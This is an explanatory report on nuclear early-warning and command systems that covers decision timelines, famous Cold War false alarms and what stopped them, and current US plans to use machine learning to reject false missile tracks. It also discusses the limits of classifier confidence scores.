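# AI in nuclear early warning and command: failure in unfamiliar conditions and the danger of mistaking mishaps for attacks

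## What do early-warning and nuclear command systems do, and how long do they have?

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, software and crews that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect missile launches and judge whether an attack is under way. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the equipment, procedures and people through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how the armed services added these systems piece by piece from the 1950s onward. They did so under a requirement that officials call "always/never", which means that the forces must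 always be able to carry out a president's order to launch and that no weapon may ever go off without one.

The US military wants machine learning, software that engineers train on examples instead of programming with explicit rules, to take over some of the sorting of sensor data. The risk depends a good deal on how long crews have to examine a warning and which mistakes someone later in the process can still catch.

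### From launch to briefing

Infrared sensors on satellites can detect a large rocket because the heat of its exhaust plume stands out against the background of the Earth. The main American satellites orbit about 22,000 miles up, where they match the Earth's rotation and so stay over the same region. The command-and-control specialist Bruce Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, put the first detection at about a minute after lift-off.

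At that point there is only a bright spot in an image. Software has to link successive spots into a track, a series of detections that it treats as one moving object. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how this should work on the low-orbit satellites that the Pentagon is now building. A processor on each satellite searches the raw images for possible missiles and joins the detections into a two-dimensional track that records position, motion across the field of view and brightness. Software on the ground then builds a three-dimensional track by combining those from several satellites, which have viewed the object from different angles. The first step assumes that the spots belong together, and the second assumes that different satellites have recorded the same object.

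Next, someone has to judge whether the object is a threat. Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes the 2011 rules for this work from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters for American nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced parts of them. STRATCOM divides warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out an event from noise such as the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using features such as location and direction to separate threatening launches from harmless ones, and notification means passing the result to the command centres. According to Hayes, crews at the main satellite ground site in Colorado see six to 20 missiles even on an uneventful shift, and hundreds may be launched in a day during a war.

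A real launch can look threatening for a few minutes and then turn out to be routine. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US records, has an account of one such case from a 14 March during the Cold War. Sensors detected Soviet launches from the Kurile Islands, which was not unusual, but one missile's possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called a threat assessment conference and closed it five minutes later, once they knew that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka. By then, Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness and the emergency airborne command post had begun to roll.

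If the track still looks dangerous, officers at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, state how confident they are. Staff connect the president to a conference call with whichever senior advisers they can reach. Blair noted that some advisers fail to join in time and the rest only listen unless the president asks for their views. The STRATCOM commander describes the threat and the possible responses. Large radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers use the measurements to refine the predicted impact points.

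Blair put minutes to the whole sequence for a Russian land-based missile. The figures are an outside analyst's estimate, not an official timetable.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellite detects the plume |
| 4 | Warning crews report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If it is medium or high, staff notify the president and assemble the conference |
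| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM commander briefs the president |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; crews confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | President deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | President chooses a response and proves their identity |
| 18 to 20 | Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Missile crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
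| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

### What the clock leaves

Warheads start to land at minute 27. The president begins to deliberate at minute ten, and the last missile leaves its silo ten minutes after the president's choice. For every missile to launch before the warheads land, the president must decide within seven minutes. The crews who first assess the warning have three minutes from the satellite detection to make their confidence report.

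The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts give the president less than ten minutes to decide. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Jeffrey Lewis subtracts the time needed to confirm that the attack is real and to launch the missiles, which leaves two or three minutes at best. The estimates all start from the same half-hour but differ in how much time they allow for the steps before and after the decision.

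The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a missile from a submarine close to the US coast at perhaps half as long, around 15 minutes. On Blair's figures, it takes ten minutes to brief the president and five more to get from a decision to the first silo launch. That would leave the president no time to decide, and most of the US missiles would still be in their silos when the 15 minutes ran out. This estimate is rough, since crews could presumably hurry some of the steps and a coastal radar would detect such a missile sooner than one crossing the Arctic. Even so, these savings seem unlikely to allow enough time for deliberation.

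### Launch on warning

This deadline matters only if a president wants to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The idea is about as old as the sensors. According to the National Security Archive, White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out in mid-1959 that early detection could give the United States time to fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them. The first missile-warning radars then gave commanders about 15 minutes' notice. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the option entered the American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

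The case for being able to launch before incoming warheads arrive rests mainly on the vulnerability of missiles in silos. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that submarines on patrol are very hard to destroy and that bombers can leave their bases if they have enough warning. A missile in a silo cannot move, but an attacker has less reason to strike the silos if it suspects they will be empty when its warheads arrive. Critics, whose view the Council on Foreign Relations summarises, answer that a miscalculation is most likely when one person with sole authority has only a few minutes to respond to a warning.

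Chambers and colleagues think the critics overstate the pressure. Successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and a president can always wait for more information. They think the urge to fire the silo missiles would be strong only during a massive strike with a high chance of success, which they consider extremely unlikely. They also expect the president and advisers to move back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, rather than proceed straight from alarm to launch as is usually pictured, and they say a nuclear response is not the presumed result.

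Chambers and colleagues are right that nothing compels a launch. But the option remains, and the conference system allows a very quick decision. They also acknowledge that a president who feared losing the command network, or not surviving, might feel pressure to order strikes early. Blair, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), said that after an order for immediate response, the land-based missiles would fire in two minutes and the submarines in 15, and that there is no way to reverse it.

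Much less is public about the other nuclear powers. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe Russia's network as broadly similar to the American one, vast and decades old, with hundreds of nodes on the ground, in the air and in space under a single decision-maker. China's is much simpler, and its engineers can bring in new technology quickly because they have no Cold War hardware to refit. Neither government publishes anything like the audits and declassified instructions that let researchers trace the American sequence, so any timetable for Moscow or Beijing rests on thinner evidence. Hayes ends his analysis by hoping that other nuclear states will begin to share their procedures.

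### Two sensors and two kinds of error

Under American rules, crews look for agreement between two kinds of sensor before they assess a warning as a real attack. The Congressional Research Service describes this practice, officially called dual phenomenology, as the use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. Solar glare may look like a missile plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track, and a faulty radar produces no heat for the satellites to detect. The protection holds as long as no single fault can affect both kinds of sensor.

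It is less clear how early in the sequence the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, and Chambers and colleagues place the requirement before the conference. In Blair's timetable, though, the radars report between minutes 10 and 15, after the crews have given their first judgement and the president has been briefed, all on infrared data. *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air & Space Forces Magazine article by a serving Air Force officer, also allows for earlier action. It says that no significant action follows until a second source confirms the sighting, but makes an exception for "early, substantial single-source evidence". The rule probably applies to deciding that an attack is under way, while a strong signal from one type of sensor is enough for people to start acting.

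Crews can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning of an attack or launch that is not happening, and a missed attack is a real one that the system fails to report. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection until they reached their targets. Making a detector more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. STRATCOM's rules describe the trade-off between doing the job and producing anomalous reports as adjustable, and add that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

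The United States uses the same satellites to warn troops in the field and to detect an attack on its own territory, but it balances speed against accuracy differently for each. For troops within range of short-range missiles, commanders have adopted "assured warning", which means sending reports as fast as possible and accepting that more of them will be false, since a soldier who takes cover unnecessarily loses only a few minutes. For warning of an attack on the United States itself, STRATCOM demands information that is timely, accurate and "unambiguous". That last word recurs often in the rules, and Hayes calls the expectation likely misleading, "if not delusional".

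In the regional system, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against sending one by accident. The site commander may reduce that to one action in a crisis or war. Failing to report a missile counts as "mission failure", while a false report is corrected with a cancellation message. These priorities are sensible when the reports go to soldiers looking for shelter, but more worrying if a report reaches people who are thinking about nuclear forces.

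### What a trained classifier does

In the early-warning systems that Saltini and colleagues describe, software raises an alert when the data cross a threshold that someone has chosen in advance, such as a significant heat signature or a ballistic path. Engineers can write this kind of rule by hand.

A machine-learning component gets its rule from examples. For example, engineers might collect several thousand infrared recordings and label each with its known cause (missile launch, solar glare or forest fire). They then train a model, which is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. A program feeds in one recording, compares the model's answer with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the answer closer to the label. After many passes through these examples, called the training set, the model separates the three categories well. The engineers then test it on labelled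 recordings that they kept out of the training set.

A model that sorts inputs into categories in this way is called a classifier. It gives a confidence score along with its answer. To produce this score, the model usually computes a raw score for each category, then the software raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total. Raw scores of 4 for launch, 1 for glare and 0 for fire become 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which give shares of 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent.

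The calculation makes the shares add up to 100 per cent across the categories the engineers listed, and would do so even for a recording of something outside those categories. The first figure therefore isn't necessarily a 93.6 per cent chance that a missile is in the air. Someone must also still choose the threshold for an alert. At 95 per cent, the crew would never hear of a real launch that scored 93.6, while at 90 they would hear of it and of every patch of glare that scored 91.

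## What went wrong in the Cold War false alarms, and what stopped them?

Warning crews faced the trade-off in setting a detection threshold long before anyone could train a classifier to help them. By the late 1970s American satellites were comparing each hot spot with infrared signatures from earlier Soviet launches, and some natural sources matched too well for crews to ignore. After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), called the balance between missing launches and overwhelming crews with false detections "a continuing problem".

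Their report counts how often officers had to discuss a doubtful signal. A missile display conference was a telephone call between duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon and a reserve site in Maryland. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

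| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

On average, then, crews examined a possible threat to North America about every four days. Only four warnings in 18 months led to a threat assessment conference. One came from a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, which detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Another came from a real Soviet training launch from the Kurile Islands, and was probably the March alarm that set the emergency airborne command post rolling. Exercise data caused the third, and a faulty chip caused the fourth.

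The table leaves out false messages that NORAD's own computers and communications equipment produced. NORAD kept no record of these messages before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only say that they might occur two or three times a year.

Five false alarms from the Cold War have become famous. In 1960, 1967 and 1983, a natural signal confused a radar or computer program whose designers had not allowed for it. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked properly, and the false warning arose in the equipment that processed and passed on their data.

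### Natural signals that looked hostile

The American warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain began as the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the Air Force started building in 1958. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, planners wanted the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. Ray's summary of their requirements does not mention the Moon. The Greenland site, at Thule, began operating on about 1 October 1960 with four scanning radars. It was also meant to have a tracking radar to reduce false alarms by following individual objects, but builders did not finish it until the following July.

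On 5 October the Thule radars picked up strong echoes from the direction of the Soviet Union. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. An echo from 4,800 kilometres away, about the limit of Thule's intended range, takes 0.03 seconds to return. These echoes came from the rising Moon and took 2.6 seconds, by which time the radar had sent out many newer pulses. The equipment matched each late echo with a recent pulse, so it placed the object far too close. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the echoes looked on the screens exactly like reflections from much nearer missiles.

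Accounts differ on how frightening this was. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that NORAD received signals of a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent, and Time described bombers poised on runways across the continent. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified history for the Defense Department, describe a much less alarming event, in which the computers predicted no impact points and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Another piece in Time agrees about the impact points and adds that the computers showed no point of origin for the more than one hundred objects. A ballistic missile must have both a launch point and an impact point, so officers had a good physical reason to doubt the alarm.

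According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a senior NORAD officer relaxed on learning that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The story may be true, but Wainstein and colleagues do not mention it in their account of the alarm.

Stone and Banner, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, credit an Air Force captain at Thule. NORAD staff had to speak to the site by telephone before they could alert the president or the bombers, and the captain asked for time to check the radar. He switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, saw the echoes stop, and concluded that they came from the Moon. As they describe it, the test shows only that the radar was receiving real reflections of its own pulses, and reflections from missiles would have stopped too. The delay of more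 than two seconds before the echoes faded would have pointed to the Moon. Stone and Banner also date the alarm to 6 September, when the site was not yet in service, so the October date is more likely to be right.

Engineers then eliminated the problem by changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds, so that the receiver would be tuned to another frequency by the time an echo came back from the Moon. A team from Lincoln Laboratory, the research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had helped design BMEWS, suggested the change.

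The Sun caused the next alarm. On 23 May 1967, a group of sunspots produced several enormous flares and one of the strongest bursts of radio noise of the century. In *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues reconstructed the episode from scientific records and the memories of people who served in the Air Force at the time. Radars detect very faint echoes, and strong radio noise at their operating frequency drowns those echoes out. Nobody measured the Sun's output at 440 megahertz, the frequency the BMEWS radars used, but readings at neighbouring frequencies were so high that Knipp and colleagues consider extreme interference virtually certain.

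Officers had never seen a solar burst like this and took it for jamming. Their fear was reasonable, since an attacker would want to blind the radars before launching missiles, and commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning sensors as a potential act of war. The United States was also fighting in Vietnam and watching a growing crisis in the Middle East. The three radar sites were thousands of kilometres apart, but the Sun was above the horizon at all of them, so their trouble was not three independent pieces of evidence, though it could easily have seemed so. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or disturbance misleads several supposedly separate checks at once.

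SAC got its bombers ready to take off. Knipp told Earth Magazine that some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway, though no detailed records from the bases exist. Staff at a small solar forecasting centre found the real cause. The Air Force had opened the centre in the autumn of 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and later moved it into NORAD's headquarters. The staff had reports from solar observatories and could show senior officers that the Sun was a likely source of the interference. According to National Geographic, this took them about ten minutes.

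Knipp and colleagues think a bomber launch would have been especially dangerous that day. The solar storm was disrupting long-range radio, and they say SAC trained its crews to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall order. This is hard to reconcile with Wainstein and colleagues, who write that SAC could launch bombers on an uncertain warning without committing them to strike. If crews needed a further order before attacking, a radio blackout would have kept it from reaching them. The military side of the 1967 story is less certain than the solar science because it depends heavily on recollections and on memorial tributes to one of the officers.

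Solar interference continued after the Cold War. Knipp and colleagues quote an Air Force log from July 2002 in which a NORAD radar site reported several incoming objects during a solar flare. By then, the Air Force had a space weather centre, which had already issued a warning.

In the Soviet case, a computer program failed to filter out the natural signal. The Soviet Union had accepted its first warning satellites, known as Oko, for service in December 1982. On the night of 26 September 1983, the software that processed their data reported a missile launch from the United States. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, it reported several more within minutes, which raised the warning to the level of a missile attack. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, puts the total at five missiles. The alarm went automatically to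 the headquarters of the early-warning army and apparently to the General Staff, which ran the Soviet armed forces.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command centre. His crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He later explained that he thought a surprise attack unlikely even in a tense year, that the Americans would hardly begin a war with a handful of missiles, and that the system was too new to trust. A high-level commission later found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

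Petrov's crew found nothing broken because, as far as anyone knows, nothing was broken. The same was true at Thule, where the radar measured real echoes, and in 1967, when the receivers picked up real radio noise. All three systems would have passed a test for faulty parts. Two of them were also very new. Thule had been operating for days and Oko for nine months. NORAD had also accepted a major upgrade to BMEWS eight days before the 1967 storm, but the burst was so large that the timing may be a coincidence.

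### False data inside the network

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a huge Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The attack was a simulation that had entered the computers handling live warnings. It had none of the oddities of the false alarm at Thule, because specialists had designed it to look realistic.

Hart and Goldwater call this an inadvertent introduction of simulated data. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* gives the more familiar version, that someone loaded a realistic training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive says the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked computer system. The training-tape version suggests a careless technician, while the testing version would put more of the blame on the people who allowed testing on a live system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that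 Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that, in either case, the system's design let the false data spread widely through the nuclear command network.

The military response went further than in any of the other American alarms described here. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, citing the New York Times, reports that ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada and that missile bases went on a low level of alert. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president. Meanwhile, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites, and neither showed any missiles. Determining that the alarm was false reportedly took six to eight minutes.

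The phone call that is the most dramatic part of the story may not have happened that night. In a memoir that Unredacted (2012) quotes, the former defence secretary Robert Gates says that a military assistant, William Odom, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. But in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a news report from the time, Defense Department officials said that nobody had thought the alert urgent enough to notify top officials. Odom's own notes, released in 2020, also raise doubts about the call, and Brzezinski may have confused two separate alarms.

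Soviet crews had made much the same mistake. On 13 January 1978, Podvig writes, a senior Communist Party official visited a radar site in the Far East. To demonstrate the system, the site's commander ran the operational computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979 another Soviet computer treated the path of an American missile, which engineers used for calibration, as real.

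The American false alarms of 1980 began with messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to test the telephone lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip in the equipment that assembled them began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the SAC duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews switched the engines off. Then the display showed land-based missiles, and some time later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

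Within minutes, all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens did not change as they would in an attack, and the screens at SAC and the Pentagon showed different attacks. Staff at SAC could compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own because the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD.

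The alarm still took a while to end. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also triggered protective measures, and the airborne command post of US forces in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was coming.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that the same equipment had already produced a false warning on 28 May. It lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. After 3 June, engineers installed a program to recognise the error if it returned. On 6 June NORAD tried to reproduce the fault by setting up its computers as they had been on 3 June, and the error recurred. The new program did not identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This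 time there was no threat assessment conference, and the president's airborne command post did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Investigators traced the fault to a single integrated circuit. Four organisations studied the tarnish on its pins and agreed that it had not caused the fault. NORAD's staff had never been able to see what their equipment was sending to the other command posts, so engineers gave them a display that showed it. They also changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first.

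### Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They said that the electronics had produced false information but people had judged it correctly, and that starting a bomber's engines did not send it to attack. They saw the early alert as prudent, since bombers had only minutes to escape a real strike. According to Time, Brown's memorandum to Carter similarly said there was no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable step on the basis of ambiguous computer data, though Brown also told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". An opinion piece in Warrior Maven uses the Senate report to argue that later talk of a near miss is "greatly exaggerated", and stresses that no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

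The political scientist Scott Sagan was much less reassured. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to nuclear weapons. Perrow held that some systems have so many interacting parts, and leave people so little time to step in, that serious accidents will eventually happen however careful people are. Extra safety devices may not solve this, because each one adds parts that can fail or interact unexpectedly. Sagan also argued that secrecy and fear of blame stop military organisations from learning properly from near misses. On this view, a long period without disaster is due in large part to luck.

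The events of June 1980 fit Sagan's argument about safety devices well. NORAD sent test messages to make its communications more reliable, but those messages allowed one bad chip to produce a false attack warning. Officers called a conference to end the alarm, and the conference led another command aircraft to take off in the Pacific. The second alarm happened because engineers were looking for the cause of the first. Soon after the Senate report appeared, The Harvard Crimson drew attention to the Pacific take-off and warned that mistaken preparations might lead the Soviet Union to launch a real attack.

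But the same events also support the senators. In both 1979 and 1980, officers could bypass the faulty computers and check the sensors directly, and the sensors showed no incoming missiles. They could do this because the designers had provided separate routes for the data and crews knew how to use them. The system might have failed if the false data had entered through the sensors' own feeds, or if the officers had been less ready to doubt their screens. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that tensions with Moscow were low in November 1979, which helped people to be sceptical from the start.

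Luck seems to have mattered more in the three natural cases. Checking the raw data helped less there, because the misleading signal was in the raw data. At Thule, the Moon's echoes happened not to let the computers calculate an impact point. In 1967 the right specialists were in the building, but the Air Force had set up their office less than two years earlier. Petrov had a picture to compare with the computer's result, and he was willing to trust the picture.

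The senators noticed confusion in the command posts even after officers had recognised the June data as false. They were uneasy about whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it, and their verdict did not settle that question. A crew that learns to distrust its screens is better protected against false alarms, but may be slower to believe a true one. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

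Podvig argues that the Soviet Union had no plan to launch on warning in 1983, which is a further reason to doubt the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Soviet planners had considered launch on warning around 1970 and rejected it, because their radars stood on or near Soviet territory and could not detect missiles early enough, and because they expected enough of their own missiles to survive an attack. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would have asked the leadership for a "preliminary command", which connected the system that carried launch orders but did not launch any missiles. Soviet leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their own soil.

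Podvig thinks other officers would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false whatever Petrov had said, and calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He takes the same view of the alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Bruce Blair disagreed about 1983. He thought that if officers had told Soviet leaders an attack was under way, the leaders would have had only a couple of minutes to decide and would have chosen to retaliate.

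Podvig's case is the stronger one, because it rests on how the Soviet command system worked rather than on a guess about what frightened leaders would do. He gives an example from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised it as a mistake and ignored it. Soviet officers knew that their equipment was unreliable, so they distrusted its warnings. Still, Podvig had to rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, as there are almost no documents on Soviet accidents. He also does not dismiss the danger, because he thinks that nuclear command systems have the features that make normal accidents likely, and that secrecy limits what their operators can learn.

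The delay that protected the Soviet Union may also be less dependable now. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have not changed much and that the wording may be partly meant to keep an attacker guessing, but outsiders cannot check this.

The fact that none of these alarms led to a war is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of a false alarm causing a nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of the Cold War's 40 or so years, the world would still have had about a 67 per cent chance of avoiding one (0.99 to the power of 40). If the yearly risk had been ten times smaller, the chance would have been 96 per cent. Survival was likely in both cases, so it does little to show which estimate is closer to the truth. The evidence is also subject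 to a selection effect, because a full nuclear war might have left no Senate report, no declassified history and few people to read them. Any full record of false alarms that we can study therefore probably comes from a history in which no such war happened.

The individual cases are more useful than the total because they show which checks caught an error and how much had already happened by then. But they are not a representative sample. People tend to remember the alarms that make good stories, and those stories get exaggerated, as the 99.9 per cent certainty at Thule and Brzezinski's telephone call suggest. Other alarms stay hidden for a long time. The 1967 alarm, in which bombers started their engines, came to wide attention through a scientific paper published 49 years later.

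## Where is machine learning used or planned in warning and command, and why?

American warning crews still spend much of their time on signals that don't come from missiles. The Space Force runs the main US warning satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Sodders (2023) reports in an official account, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. Almost all of these events are false tracks that go no further than the crews, unlike the alarms of 1979 and 1980, which set aircraft moving. The figures imply only about five real events a month, but Hayes reported six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift, so the two counts probably measure different things.

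### Software for rejecting false tracks

The clearest public plan for machine learning in missile warning is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, a project that began as an entry in a staff competition. In 2022 the Space Force's procurement arm awarded $3 million to the project's team under Anita McCorvey, whose office maintains the warning satellites' systems. The total budget was $5.4 million, and the defence company Northrop Grumman developed the software.

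The company's engineers built the model using historical SBIRS tracks, both real and false, according to Northrop Grumman's product page *Ground Systems*. The model uses dozens of features of each new track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. For example, sunlight reflecting off a cloud may be as bright as a rocket plume, but it does not climb and accelerate as a rocket does. The Space Force intended to add the model to the existing system without disrupting the software that already processed the data.

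Sodders reports a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, in which the method could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real events. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real, and if only a few were, discarding none of them means little. Northrop Grumman gives the reduction as 70 per cent on its own page and does not explain the difference.

The descriptions also differ on what happens to a track that the model classifies as doubtful. John Stengel, who directs the company's work in this area, told C4ISRNET that the software would still show it to the operator, with a warning that it did not look like a real missile. Sodders describes a system that reduces the number of false events operators see. The crew can overrule a label, but if the software hides a real missile that the model has misclassified, they would have no chance to notice the error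 and could miss an attack. The finished design may hide the obvious errors and label the rest. Stengel also said that when other countries develop or modify weapons, engineers have to add them to the training data.

The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by March 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported that operational use would start that year. Neither the Space Force nor the company seems to have announced that operational use began. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still discussed what the software could do "if successful". The Space Force may have started using it without an announcement, or moved the work into its newer ground system.

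### The new ground system and the 2026 request

That newer system is called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), and its software turns raw satellite data into tracks. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted it for operations on 23 September 2025. Its developer, SciTec (2025), says that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every level of processing, and that this makes the system far more sensitive. In their official announcements, Space Systems Command and Space Operations Command describe faster and more accurate processing but do not mention machine learning. American missile warning probably already uses some machine learning, but the public evidence is a press release in which the contractor does not specify which steps depend on it.

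The 11th Squadron's warnings go to troops in the field, so the software has gone first to the users for whom a false report does the least harm. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron has what the Space Force calls a "no-fail" mission, apparently watching for attacks on the United States itself. Space Systems Command expected FORGE to support that squadron by early 2027. A SciTec executive had given 2026 as the target in *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning*, a sponsored interview in Breaking Defense.

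The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the US military, has since asked companies for a broader system. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* request, which has a deadline of 24 September 2026, calls for software that combines live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software should also attribute events to particular actors or weapons. It must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two.

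Each alert would carry a confidence score. The alerts must suit analysts who check each one, people who supervise and can step in, or automated workflows. The software must also send its results directly to other machines in command-and-control systems.

The speed requirement suggests that the main purpose is missile defence. On Blair's timetable, crews have three minutes between the first detection and their confidence report, so saving a few seconds of processing would help them little. Those seconds could matter a great deal to someone aiming an interceptor, and Military Times discusses the project in the context of missile defence. The request does not mention nuclear command, but it covers satellite and radar data on missiles, which nuclear warning also depends on.

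Two of the Defense Innovation Unit's requirements could affect how much a crew should trust the result. The unit wants "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded, although poor data should normally lower confidence. It also wants a record of where each piece of information came from, which could be a valuable safeguard. In 1979 and 1980, officers identified the false alarms by checking the sensors' own data, and a single merged picture would make that harder unless a crew could separate the sources again.

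### What Strategic Command wants

Automation is not new in nuclear warning and command. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a NORAD tool, Pathfinder, that already combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors.

Commanders have become more open about wanting more AI. Mishra and Reiner point out that the government's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same statement, which Hays (2026) quotes at length in *On the Precipice*, Cotton also referred to bringing machine learning into "the nuclear systems architecture" and promised that humans would stay in control of decisions to use nuclear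 weapons.

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) gives more specific examples. Cotton imagined a president asking how to carry out a particular plan. He wanted to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of the couple of hours the work might now take. He also hoped AI could process intelligence, track the state of his own forces and use terabytes of data that would otherwise be wasted.

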